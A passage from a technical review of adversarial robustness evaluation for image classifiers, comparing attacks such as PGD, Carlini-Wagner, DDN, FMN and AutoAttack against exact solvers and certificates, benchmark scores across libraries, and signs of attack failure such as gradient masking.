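| Closest of seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% | 80% | 98% |

An overestimate of 19.4% moves a step of the curve from 4/255 to about 4.8/255. More iterations do not seem to fix this on CIFAR-10. Using 200 iterations per run and larger steps instead of 5,000 iterations left PGD's overestimate almost the same, at 20.2%. On MNIST, the same change raised it from 11.0% to 16.2%.

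Marro and Lombardi measured the distance to any change in the network's own answer, so their distances belong to the margin curve.

### How the gap looks at a single radius

Tjeng and colleagues instead measured the vertical gap, which is the number of images that PGD fails to break at a given radius although an adversarial example exists. For some MNIST networks, their solver determined whether an adversarial example exists for every test image within its limit of 1,200 seconds, which gives the exact robust error. The last column below, calculated from the other three, shows the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, leaving out images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation.

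| Training and l-infinity radius | Error without perturbation | Robust error found by PGD | True robust error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Robust loss, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Robust loss, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Robust loss, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Robust loss, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

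Each row describes a separate network, trained for robustness at about the radius shown, so the rows do not form a single curve. In the last row, PGD underestimates the robust error by almost ten points.

The estimated distances may be close to the true ones despite such a gap. When Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by their true distance, PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded if that distance was well below the attack radius, but did much worse if it was just below. PGD would probably have succeeded on many of the missed images with a slightly larger radius. If so, the estimated curve lies a little to the right of the true one, and the vertical gap is large only where the curve is steep.

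Tjeng and colleagues point out that this weakness could make a network look robust when it is not, if training placed as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the test radius. A full curve should expose most such networks, because PGD would succeed on the same images at a somewhat larger radius.

The CIFAR-10 results give some support to the crossing curves of Risse and colleagues, which depend on PGD not having missed 19 percentage points more on the robust-loss model at 8/255. Tjeng and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained with a robust loss. PGD missed between 1.6 and 2.0 points on a small convolutional network at 2/255, and about one point on a residual network at 8/255. These are not the same models, but an error of 19 points would be far larger than the errors found on them.

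### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Carlini and colleagues compared the attack with Reluplex on the 35 l-infinity cases that the solver finished on both of their networks, and found no sign that the attack did worse on the adversarially trained one. The solver's examples were 12.3% closer than the attack's on the ordinary network and 11.2% closer on the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training raised the true mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. It raised the attack's estimate from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

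The exact distances also showed, though the means do not, that adversarial training had moved the nearest adversarial example closer in seven of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

For each of Marro and Lombardi's six architectures, the closest result of the seven attacks was further from the true distance on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The mean overestimate rises only from 3.1% to 5.2% on MNIST and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10. Comparing mean distances would therefore overstate the benefit of adversarial training by about 2%. That hardly matters if the benefit is a factor of four, but it could matter when two defended networks have almost the same curve. The published breakdown by training method covers only the combined attacks, so the difference for PGD or Carlini-Wagner alone could be larger.

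### Can the overestimate be corrected?

If an attack overestimated every distance by the same percentage, dividing all its estimates by one number would correct the whole curve. Marro and Lombardi tested how regular the error is by fitting a straight line that predicts the true distance from the attack's estimate. For the closest of the seven attacks, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances. For PGD alone, it explained 97.5% on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10. For Carlini-Wagner alone, it explained 91.0% on MNIST and 92.6% on CIFAR-10.

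They also fitted cautious corrections for the combined attacks, including a line meant to have only 1% of the true distances below it. They fitted this line on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth was held out. With the strong attack settings, between 0.9% and 1.2% of the distances for new images fell below the line on each of the 18 networks. A line meant to have 99% of the distances below it was less reliable. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, only about 90% of the distances for new images fell below it.

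Such a correction works for new images on a network that already has some exact distances. It can't safely be applied to another network, because the mean overestimate of the same seven attacks ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across networks. A correction would be most useful for large networks, but there are no exact distances for them to fit it to. A corrected distance may also be smaller than the true one, so the corrected curve can rise above the true curve and is no longer a lower bound on robust error.

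### Certificates bound the curve from the other side

A certificate, which proves that an image has no adversarial example within some radius L, is cheaper than an exact distance because L may be much smaller than the true distance D. Together with an attack's distance D̂, it encloses the true curve:

$$P(\hat D\le\varepsilon)\;\le\;R(\varepsilon)\;\le\;P(L\le\varepsilon).$$

The simplest certificates come from interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take and passes these ranges on to the next layer. In the one-input network above, a perturbation of up to ε leaves the first unit at 3 − 4ε or more and the second at 1 + 5ε or less. The score is then at least 1 − 9ε, which certifies every radius below 1/9, or about 0.11. The true distance is 0.5, and the attack's estimate was 1. The certificate is low because it combines the worst x for the first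 unit, −ε, with the worst x for the second, +ε.

Tighter methods bound each unit by straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the connection between units. In this example, they certify every radius below 0.5. In deep networks, the errors of these bounds also accumulate. On two small MNIST networks without robust training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such certificate was less than half the true l-infinity distance. The midpoint between the certificate and the attack is therefore a poor estimate of the true distance, which on small networks is usually much closer to the distance the attack finds.

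Training can narrow the gap between the error an attack finds and the upper bound a certificate gives. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the usual trade-off: adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, while training for certification often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. One example is the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, which has 107,496 ReLU units and was trained with a robust loss. At 8/255, PGD found a robust error of 76.52%, and an earlier certificate put the error at no more than 78.52%. The exact solver narrowed this range to between 77.29% and 77.60%, but the network misclassifies 72.93% of the images even without perturbation.

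For another network, a fully connected MNIST network with only 500 hidden units that was trained for a different kind of certificate, the solver ran out of time on a sixth of the images. As a result, the network's robust error at radius 0.1 could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81%. Setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero narrowed the range to 15.03% to 18.26%, but it also changed the network slightly.

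Certificates for the l2 norm have improved more recently. Methods designed for l-infinity enclose the permitted l2 ball in a box whose corners, in n dimensions, are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) avoids much of the resulting looseness by bounding the units jointly. On the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy came close to the upper limit from PGD for most of the networks tested. Where the two are close, PGD's estimate at that radius must be nearly right, even though nobody has computed the exact distances.

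That success depended on networks whose training limits how fast their outputs can change. For networks without such training, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows the ball's shape more closely as each layer stretches and rotates it. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% with an added search over the states of the units. Gains this large mean that much of the earlier gap between attack and certificate came from weak certificates.

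Certificates can also be wrong. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built test cases with known answers, some by computing an exact l-infinity distance and setting the radius just below it. They found problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. Rounding can also make a certificate wrong, because a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with deliberately manipulated networks. One has an accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11% depending on whether the computer uses 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, and the verifiers tested did not cover all such computing environments.

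### Networks and images outside the comparisons

The exact distances come from networks far smaller than those in current use. Marro and Lombardi's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of the images correctly, and none has more than 20,000 parameters. A gap of 10% to 20% on such networks may not hold for a network with millions of parameters, where gradient descent has many more ways to miss the nearest error.

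None of the three comparisons with an exact solver used the l2 norm, the norm for which robustness curves usually rely on the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack's l-infinity version uses a different penalty and search, so its error is weak evidence of the l2 version's error. Exact solvers can handle l2 in principle, but the squared distance makes the problem quadratic.

The images a solver finishes are not a random sample either. On the ordinary network of Carlini and colleagues, the attack's mean l-infinity distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. The gap was therefore measured mainly on images close to the boundary. Marro and Lombardi left out the images without a proven minimum. These made up 12% of images on average for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but 44% for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network. They also gave the solver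 the attacks' distances as a starting limit. A good estimate leaves less to search, so the solver may have finished more often on images where the attacks had done well.

The smallest CIFAR-10 architecture, with 1,922 parameters, offers a partial check because the solver proved the minimum distance for every image in the dataset. The closest of the seven attacks overestimated that distance by 2.1% with ordinary training and 3.1% with adversarial training, similar to the overestimates on the other networks. A large error from unfinished images is therefore unlikely on this architecture.

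## How much does the choice of attack change the curve?

When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers can only compare attacks with one another. If two attacks return different distances for the same image, the smaller is closer to the true minimum, and the other attack overestimates by at least the difference. In the l-infinity norm, well-implemented attacks give nearly the same curve for most models. The differences are larger in l2, and in either norm a faulty implementation or an unusual defence can change the curve substantially.

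### Attacks that need no outer search

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a full run for each value of c, and PGD needs one for each radius. The search over c has to cover a wide range. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* plots the best c for each image on MNIST, and the values run from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. The paper's attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c and instead adjusts the perturbation's length ε after every step.

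DDN starts at the original image x with a perturbation δ of zero and ε = 1. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at the current image and scale it to length α.
2. Add the result to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, add it to x, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

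In symbols,

$$\delta_k=\delta_{k-1}+\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \varepsilon_k=(1\mp\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1},\qquad x_k=\operatorname{clip}\Big(x+\varepsilon_k\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}\Big),$$

with the minus sign if the previous image was adversarial. The attack returns the closest adversarial image it has met.

The gradient therefore affects only the direction of the perturbation, and the classifier's prediction affects only its length. This makes cross-entropy safe to use here, although it leads to needlessly large perturbations in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

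The paper sets γ to 0.05 and lowers α from 1 to 0.01 over the run. One hundred consecutive 5% reductions shrink ε from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness levels, so even a 100-iteration run can reach the smallest change an image file can store.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and the point at l2 distance 0.2, DDN has the right direction from the first step. The perturbation's length first rises to 1.05, then falls by 5% per iteration and drops below 0.2 at the 34th iteration. After that, the perturbed point alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each step down and up multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. The successful perturbations therefore have lengths 0.2034, 0.2029, 0.2024 and so on, and after 45 iterations the estimate is 0.2004.

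DDN works only for l2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms with an attack called FMN. DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to exactly ε, which hinders the search in other norms. FMN shortens the perturbation only when it exceeds ε, as PGD does. Until its first success, it sets the radius by the same linear estimate that APGDmin uses at its start,

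$$\varepsilon_k=\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\frac{L}{\|\nabla L\|_q},$$

where L is the right label's lead in logits and q is the index of the dual norm. After the first success, FMN grows and shrinks ε by a factor that approaches 1 over the run, so the oscillation around the boundary dies down.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, is closer to DeepFool. Both attacks find the nearest boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image, but DeepFool projects only that image onto it, and nothing draws its search back towards the original. FAB projects both the current image and the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight of the original's projection is

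$$\min\Big(\frac{d}{d+d_{\text{orig}}},\ \alpha_{\max}\Big),$$

where d and d_orig are the distances of the current image and the original from the estimated boundary. When the current image is close to the boundary, d is small and FAB stays near it, because the linear approximation holds only nearby. After each success, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back to the original and continues.

FAB has no step size, and multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change its result, though it can change the Carlini-Wagner attack's. However, Pintor and colleagues point out that FAB needs gradients for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand classes.

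A third group of attacks keeps the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack but adjusts its weight during the run. The theory of constrained optimisation says that there is a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, at which the pull of the distance term and the push of the penalty cancel exactly at the solution. In the linear example this weight is 0.08, the same number as the smallest c that works. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, estimate it with an attack called ALMA. Their penalty P is a smooth function of the right label's lead, and its slope at the boundary equals the current weight μ. The slope is steeper where the classifier is still right and shallower where it errs. After each step, ALMA takes the slope at the current image as a new estimate and mixes it with the old one:

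$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,P'(\text{lead}).$$

The weight therefore rises while the image is still classified correctly and falls once the label changes. The mixing prevents sudden jumps in the weight. On one MNIST image, ALMA's final perturbation had size 2.13 without the mixing and 1.71 with it. To make the lead independent of the logits' scale, ALMA divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The result is called the difference-of-logits ratio.

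Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) also treats the weight as a variable, taking descent steps on the perturbation and ascent steps on the weight. Its proximal version, PDPGD, replaces the norm's gradient with a proximal step. For the l-infinity norm, this step reduces all the largest changes to a common level, which avoids the problem Carlini and Wagner had when their penalty acted on only one pixel value at a time.

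### What the new attacks' own papers found

The 2018 comparison between DDN and the Carlini-Wagner attack used undefended networks and 1,000 images per dataset. The Carlini-Wagner attack had nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, with early stopping. The mean l2 distances were these:

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations | Gradients computed by Carlini-Wagner |
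|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 1.456 | 1.424 | 54,007 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.148 | 36,009 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.383 | 0.362 | 21,309 |

With 1,000 iterations, DDN's estimates were 2% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 4% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 23% smaller on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours, while DDN with 100 iterations took less than ten minutes. Cutting the Carlini-Wagner attack to four search steps of 25 iterations each more than tripled its ImageNet estimate, to 1.58.

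Mean distances do not show what happens to a particular part of the curve. The DDN paper also gives robust accuracy at a single l2 radius, 1.5 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, for models with three kinds of training. The last column is the best estimate in each row:

| Model | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | Closest result of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 81.8% | 42.1% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
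| MNIST, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 93.1% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with DDN | 92.7% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 38.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 64.7% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with DDN | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |

A weak attack can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. With DeepFool, the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues looks slightly more robust than the one trained with DDN, but with the combined attacks it is 20 points behind. The Carlini-Wagner attack gets every comparison in the table right. Its figures are within 1.3 points of those from the combined attacks, except for the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, where its figure is 5.7 points too high.

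Later attacks showed that even the combined figure for this model was much too high. Pintor and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model, trained by Mądry and colleagues against l-infinity perturbations, and tried up to 16 settings of each attack on each image. The median l2 distance was 4.22 for a Carlini-Wagner attack with 250 iterations per search step, 1.71 for DDN, 1.36 for FAB and 1.23 for FMN. The full-length Carlini-Wagner run in the DDN paper had given a median of 2.11, so more iterations halve the estimate but leave it about 70% above FMN's. A median of 1.23 means that robust accuracy at radius 1.5 is at most 50%, whereas the three older attacks together had given 67.3%.

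This model is an extreme case. On a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, the medians were 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.61 for FMN, and on one trained with DDN, both medians were 0.91. The Carlini-Wagner attack depended more on tuning. With one setting for all images, its median on the Mądry model rose from 0.67 to 0.86, while FMN's rose from 0.61 to 0.67.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, giving each attack 1,000 queries. At a tiny l-infinity radius of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of the images for one network and PGD on 51.0%. On the other network, each attack succeeded on 49.0%. At an l2 radius of 0.15, FMN's success rate was four to five percentage points higher than PGD's on both networks.

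### Scoring every attack against the same frontier

Each of these comparisons comes from the inventors of a new attack, who chose the models, the budgets and the versions of the rival attacks. *AttackBench* (AAAI 2025), by Cinà and colleagues, tests all attacks under the same conditions, although the group also has an interest in the outcome because it includes inventors of DDN, ALMA and FMN.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations, each with its default settings where possible. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its figures for the two datasets add up to 650. The targets are five CIFAR-10 models, tested on all 10,000 test images, and four ImageNet models, tested on 5,000 images. A wrapper around each model counts queries. Once an attack has made 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which ends the search without crashing the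 program.

The yardstick is the attack frontier, the curve that results from keeping the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks for each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy without perturbation and ε₀ the smallest radius at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. A stands for the area under a curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀. An attack's score on one model is then

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{frontier}}},$$

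and its overall score is the mean over the models. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, or 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ leaves robust accuracy at ρ throughout and scores 0.

Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images before any attack, and the frontier distances of the others are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Then ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.7, so ρε₀ = 0.56. The area under the frontier is the mean of the five distances, counting the misclassified image as 0, which is 0.28. An attack that finds distances of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 has an area of (0.1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.7)/5 = 0.31, because the area is only measured up to ε₀ and the 0.9 therefore counts as 0.7. Its score is (0.56 − 0.31)/(0.56 − 0.28) = 0.25/0.28, or 89%.

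The attack would have the same score if it had failed completely on the last image. Images near the boundary influence the score most, and the most robust image has no influence. The score also differs from the percentage error in distance. In the example, an attack that overestimates every distance by 10% scores 95%. If the mean distance of the correctly classified images were a fifth of ε₀ instead of half, the same error would lower the score by only about 2.5 points. A difference of a few points between two attacks can therefore reflect a considerable difference in distance.

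The frontier consists of attack results, so the true curve may lie beyond it. On small networks where the distances are known, the most accurate of seven attacks still overestimated them by 2% to 4% on average.

### Results with equal budgets

In l-infinity on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD, which aims at several wrong labels in turn, has the top score of 97.6, and ordinary APGD scores 97.5. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, scores 94.6, and AdvLib's version of PGD scores 93.2. The gap is smaller on ImageNet, where targeted APGD scores 99.2 and BIM scores 98.0. All of these attacks use the same search over the radius, so an old attack with a sensible search comes close to the best available.

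DDN and APGD share first place in l2 on CIFAR-10, with 92.9 each. The Carlini-Wagner attack does not come near the top, but the benchmark gave it far less computing time than its design assumes. Carlini's own settings allow 180,000 queries per image, and Cinà and colleagues shortened the search to fit into 2,000. The best Carlini-Wagner implementation in l2, AdvLib's, averages 81.8 over the five models. (The paper's list of the worst performers has a Carlini-Wagner entry with 62.5, which matches the results of ART's l-infinity version and says nothing about the l2 attack.)

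The l2 scores on each CIFAR-10 model show where the differences come from:

| Attack and source of the code | Undefended | Certified training | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| PDGD, AdvLib | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
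| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

Confidence-calibrated training teaches a model to give low-confidence predictions on perturbed images, and k-winners-take-all is a type of network unit that disturbs gradients. On the undefended and adversarially trained models, every attack except DeepFool scores at least 94, and the shortened Carlini-Wagner attack is only about two points behind DDN. Most of its overall deficit comes from the three less common defences.

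They also change the ranking of the newer attacks. ALMA is the best in the table on two models and does badly on two others. FAB is close to the best on four models, but on the fifth it finds adversarial examples for nearly all images at distances far too large to be useful. No attack in the table is within two points of the best on all five models. Choosing an attack by its average score is therefore risky when the model being measured has an unusual defence.

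### The same attack from different libraries

A paper that says only "we used PGD" leaves open which code produced the curve. Averaging the published scores over the five CIFAR-10 models gives these figures:

| Attack | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks | DeepRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, l2 | 81.8 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 64.8 | – |
| PGD, l2 | 54.7 | 79.7 | – | 82.4 | 83.0 | 58.7 |
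| FMN, l2 | 90.8 | 53.9 | – | – | – | – |
| PGD, l-infinity | 93.2 | 91.2 | – | 88.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

In l-infinity, the five versions of PGD score within five points of one another. In l2, the scores of both classic attacks differ far more between libraries than the leading attacks' scores differ from one another. No library is reliable for every attack. AdvLib has the best Carlini-Wagner attack and the best l-infinity PGD, but the worst l2 PGD. Foolbox's FMN does as well as the original code in l-infinity, but in l2 it scores 53.9, compared with 89.3 for the original.

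The query counts show some of the causes. ART's Carlini-Wagner attack computes the gradients of two logits separately, so about three quarters of its 2,000 queries are backward passes, and it completes only about half as many iterations as AdvLib's version. On the model with adversarial training and extra data, ART's attack succeeded on only 61.2% of the images, including those the model already misclassified. Its curve of robust error would level off at 61%, whereas AdvLib's rises to 99.9%. TorchAttacks stopped after about 200 iterations on the undefended model and left most of its budget unused.

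Foolbox's BIM averages 88.3 in l2, almost nine points more than its PGD. The two attacks also differ in their default step sizes, but BIM's higher average is consistent with the calculation that a random start makes PGD overestimate the distance when the number of steps is limited.

The published scores probably understate the worst failures. TorchAttacks' APGD made a single forward pass per image and found no adversarial examples for the undefended model beyond the 5.2% of images it already misclassified. Its l2 score should be zero under the formula, but the table gives 66.2. Scores for implementations that fail on many images therefore look too high, and the success rate is a better guide for these. The attack's failure seems to come from how this implementation handles batches. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time in l-infinity, it tied for first place with a score of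 98.5.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. A report of a robustness curve should therefore name the library, its version and the settings. If a second library offers the same attack, running both and keeping the smaller distance for each image protects against an error in either implementation.

### Combining several attacks

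Since no single attack reaches the frontier, it makes sense to run several. AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench ranking, contains APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, FAB, and Square, which tries random changes without using gradients. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once any of these attacks has succeeded at the chosen radius.

In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues instead chose sets of minimum-norm attacks to approximate the whole curve. They ran a pool of attacks on 30 defended models, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. The l2 pool contained DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and APGDmin, and the l-infinity pool contained FMN, PDPGD and APGDmin. They added the same restarts and targeted runs as for APGDmin to each attack that allowed them, with the same limit of 1,000 queries per run. The frontier is made up of the closest adversarial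 example that any attack in the pool found for each image.

Running all the attacks would take too many queries for routine use, so a greedy procedure builds a smaller ensemble. It starts with no attacks. Each step gives more queries to one attack, choosing the permitted increase that raises the mean score most per added query. A gain of 1 point for 100 queries thus comes before a gain of 3 points for 500. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. They used 17 of the models for the selection and kept 13 for testing, and the mean scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points.

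The selected l2 ensembles leave out DDN, which shared first place in *AttackBench*. They give ALMA 1,000 queries at every budget, although it did poorly on average in *AttackBench*. An attack's value to an ensemble depends on how often it finds a smaller perturbation than the others do. ALMA's failures on some models matter little when another attack succeeds on them.

On the 13 test models, the mean l2 score was 98.8 with 4,000 queries and 99.6 with 12,000, compared with 97.1 for AutoAttack. In l-infinity, the ensembles reached 99.3 and 99.6, and AutoAttack 99.2. This measure favours the ensembles, because the frontier consists of their own attacks and AutoAttack is not in the pool. Robust accuracy at the customary radius is a more neutral test:

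| Norm and model | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, ImageNet model I3 | 20.3% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| l2, ImageNet model I9 | 31.6% | 28.9% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 model C6 | 64.2% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 62.7% |
| l2, CIFAR-10 model C13 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| l-infinity, ImageNet model I3 | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
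| l-infinity, ImageNet model I6 | 32.2% | 33.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 model C6 | 66.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In l2, AutoAttack failed to break almost a quarter of the surviving images on model I3, although adversarial examples existed within the radius. In l-infinity, the two attacks mostly differ by a few tenths of a point, and AutoAttack is more often the stronger. Scionis and colleagues suggest that l-infinity attacks have little room for improvement because researchers have used that norm the most.

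C13 is one of four CIFAR-10 models trained against l2 perturbations, and on all four the largest ensemble and AutoAttack agree to within 0.1 points in l2. The large l2 gaps occur on models trained against l-infinity perturbations, which include all ten ImageNet models. The MNIST model on which the Carlini-Wagner attack did badly in l2 was also trained against l-infinity perturbations. An l2 curve therefore seems to need the strongest attacks when the model was trained for a different norm.

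Even so, the order of the models hardly changes. When the ten ImageNet models are ranked by robust accuracy at the customary l2 radius, AutoAttack and the largest ensemble disagree on the order of only one pair. AutoAttack puts one model of that pair ahead by 0.2 points, and the ensemble puts the other ahead by 0.1. Among strong attacks, the choice affects the height of the curve more than the ranking of clearly different models.

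The pool contains neither the Carlini-Wagner attack nor PGD in its original form, so the study can't show whether either would still improve the frontier. The 2018 table suggests that the Carlini-Wagner attack might. On the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues, adding Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to DDN lowered robust accuracy from 69.9% to 67.3%, and DeepFool was too weak on that model to explain much of the drop. We don't know whether the Carlini-Wagner attack would also help when added to FMN, ALMA and PDGD.

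### When the two classic attacks are still enough

For l-infinity curves, PGD with a search over the radius is good enough to compare models whose curves are far apart. On four of the five CIFAR-10 models in *AttackBench*, AdvLib's version of PGD scores between 94 and 97. On the fifth, the k-winners-take-all model, it scores 81.9, while targeted APGD reaches 94.7. There is little reason to use PGD in a new study, though, because APGD fits into the same search, uses the same budget and adjusts its own step size. PGD remains useful for comparison with older curves.

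The Carlini-Wagner attack is adequate for l2 curves of undefended models and models trained against l2 perturbations, if it has enough iterations and search steps. For the two models trained with DDN, the robust accuracy it measured at the tested radius was within a percentage point of the best combination's. It isn't adequate on its own for models trained against another norm, certified models or unusual defences, or for deciding between two models whose curves differ by only a few points.

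Adding DDN to a full Carlini-Wagner run and keeping the smaller distance for each image adds very little computation. In the 2018 comparison, 1,000 iterations of DDN took 2% to 5% as many gradient computations as the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a model with l-infinity training, FMN or PDGD is a sensible third attack.

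## How can a failing attack be told from a robust model?

If an attack finds no adversarial example within a radius, either none exists or the attack missed it. Both cases affect the estimated curve in the same way. Some failures change the curve's shape in a recognisable way, but others can be detected only with further tests.

### What failure looks like on a curve

The clearest sign of a failing attack is a robust error curve that levels off below 1. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an l-infinity perturbation of size 1 can turn any image into any other. If the classifier outputs at least two different labels, the true robust error at that radius is therefore 1. If the estimate stays at 0.9, the attack has failed on a tenth of the images.

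At half that radius, the robust error can be bounded without running an attack. An l-infinity perturbation of size 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, which is wrong for 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images because the ten classes are equally large. Every CIFAR-10 classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 0.9 at radius 0.5.

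A vertical jump at a round number such as 0.3 probably comes from the search. If a program records the largest radius it tried whenever it finds no adversarial example, all the failures look like successes at that radius. Recording them as infinite distances replaces the jump with a plateau. Other programs return the original image after a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports that AutoAttack does this. A script that measures only the distance then gets zero and counts the image as misclassified at every radius, which can push the estimate above the true curve. Checking the model's prediction for every returned image prevents this error.

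A shift to the right is harder to notice because the attack still succeeds and the curve has a normal shape, but the perturbations are larger than necessary. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* gives an example on an ordinary MNIST network. From a single starting point, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 97% of the images at a mean l2 distance of 2.08. With ten random starting points, it succeeded on all of them at a mean distance of 0.94. The only visible sign of the problem in the single-start curve was a plateau at 0.97.

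### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues stress that when an attack fails for this reason, it does not mean the model has fewer adversarial examples.

The best-known example is defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same size with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. The first network's output probabilities serve as training labels for the second. Because the softmax divides the logits by T during training, the second network learns logits about T times as large. T is set back to 1 after training. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled with T = 100.

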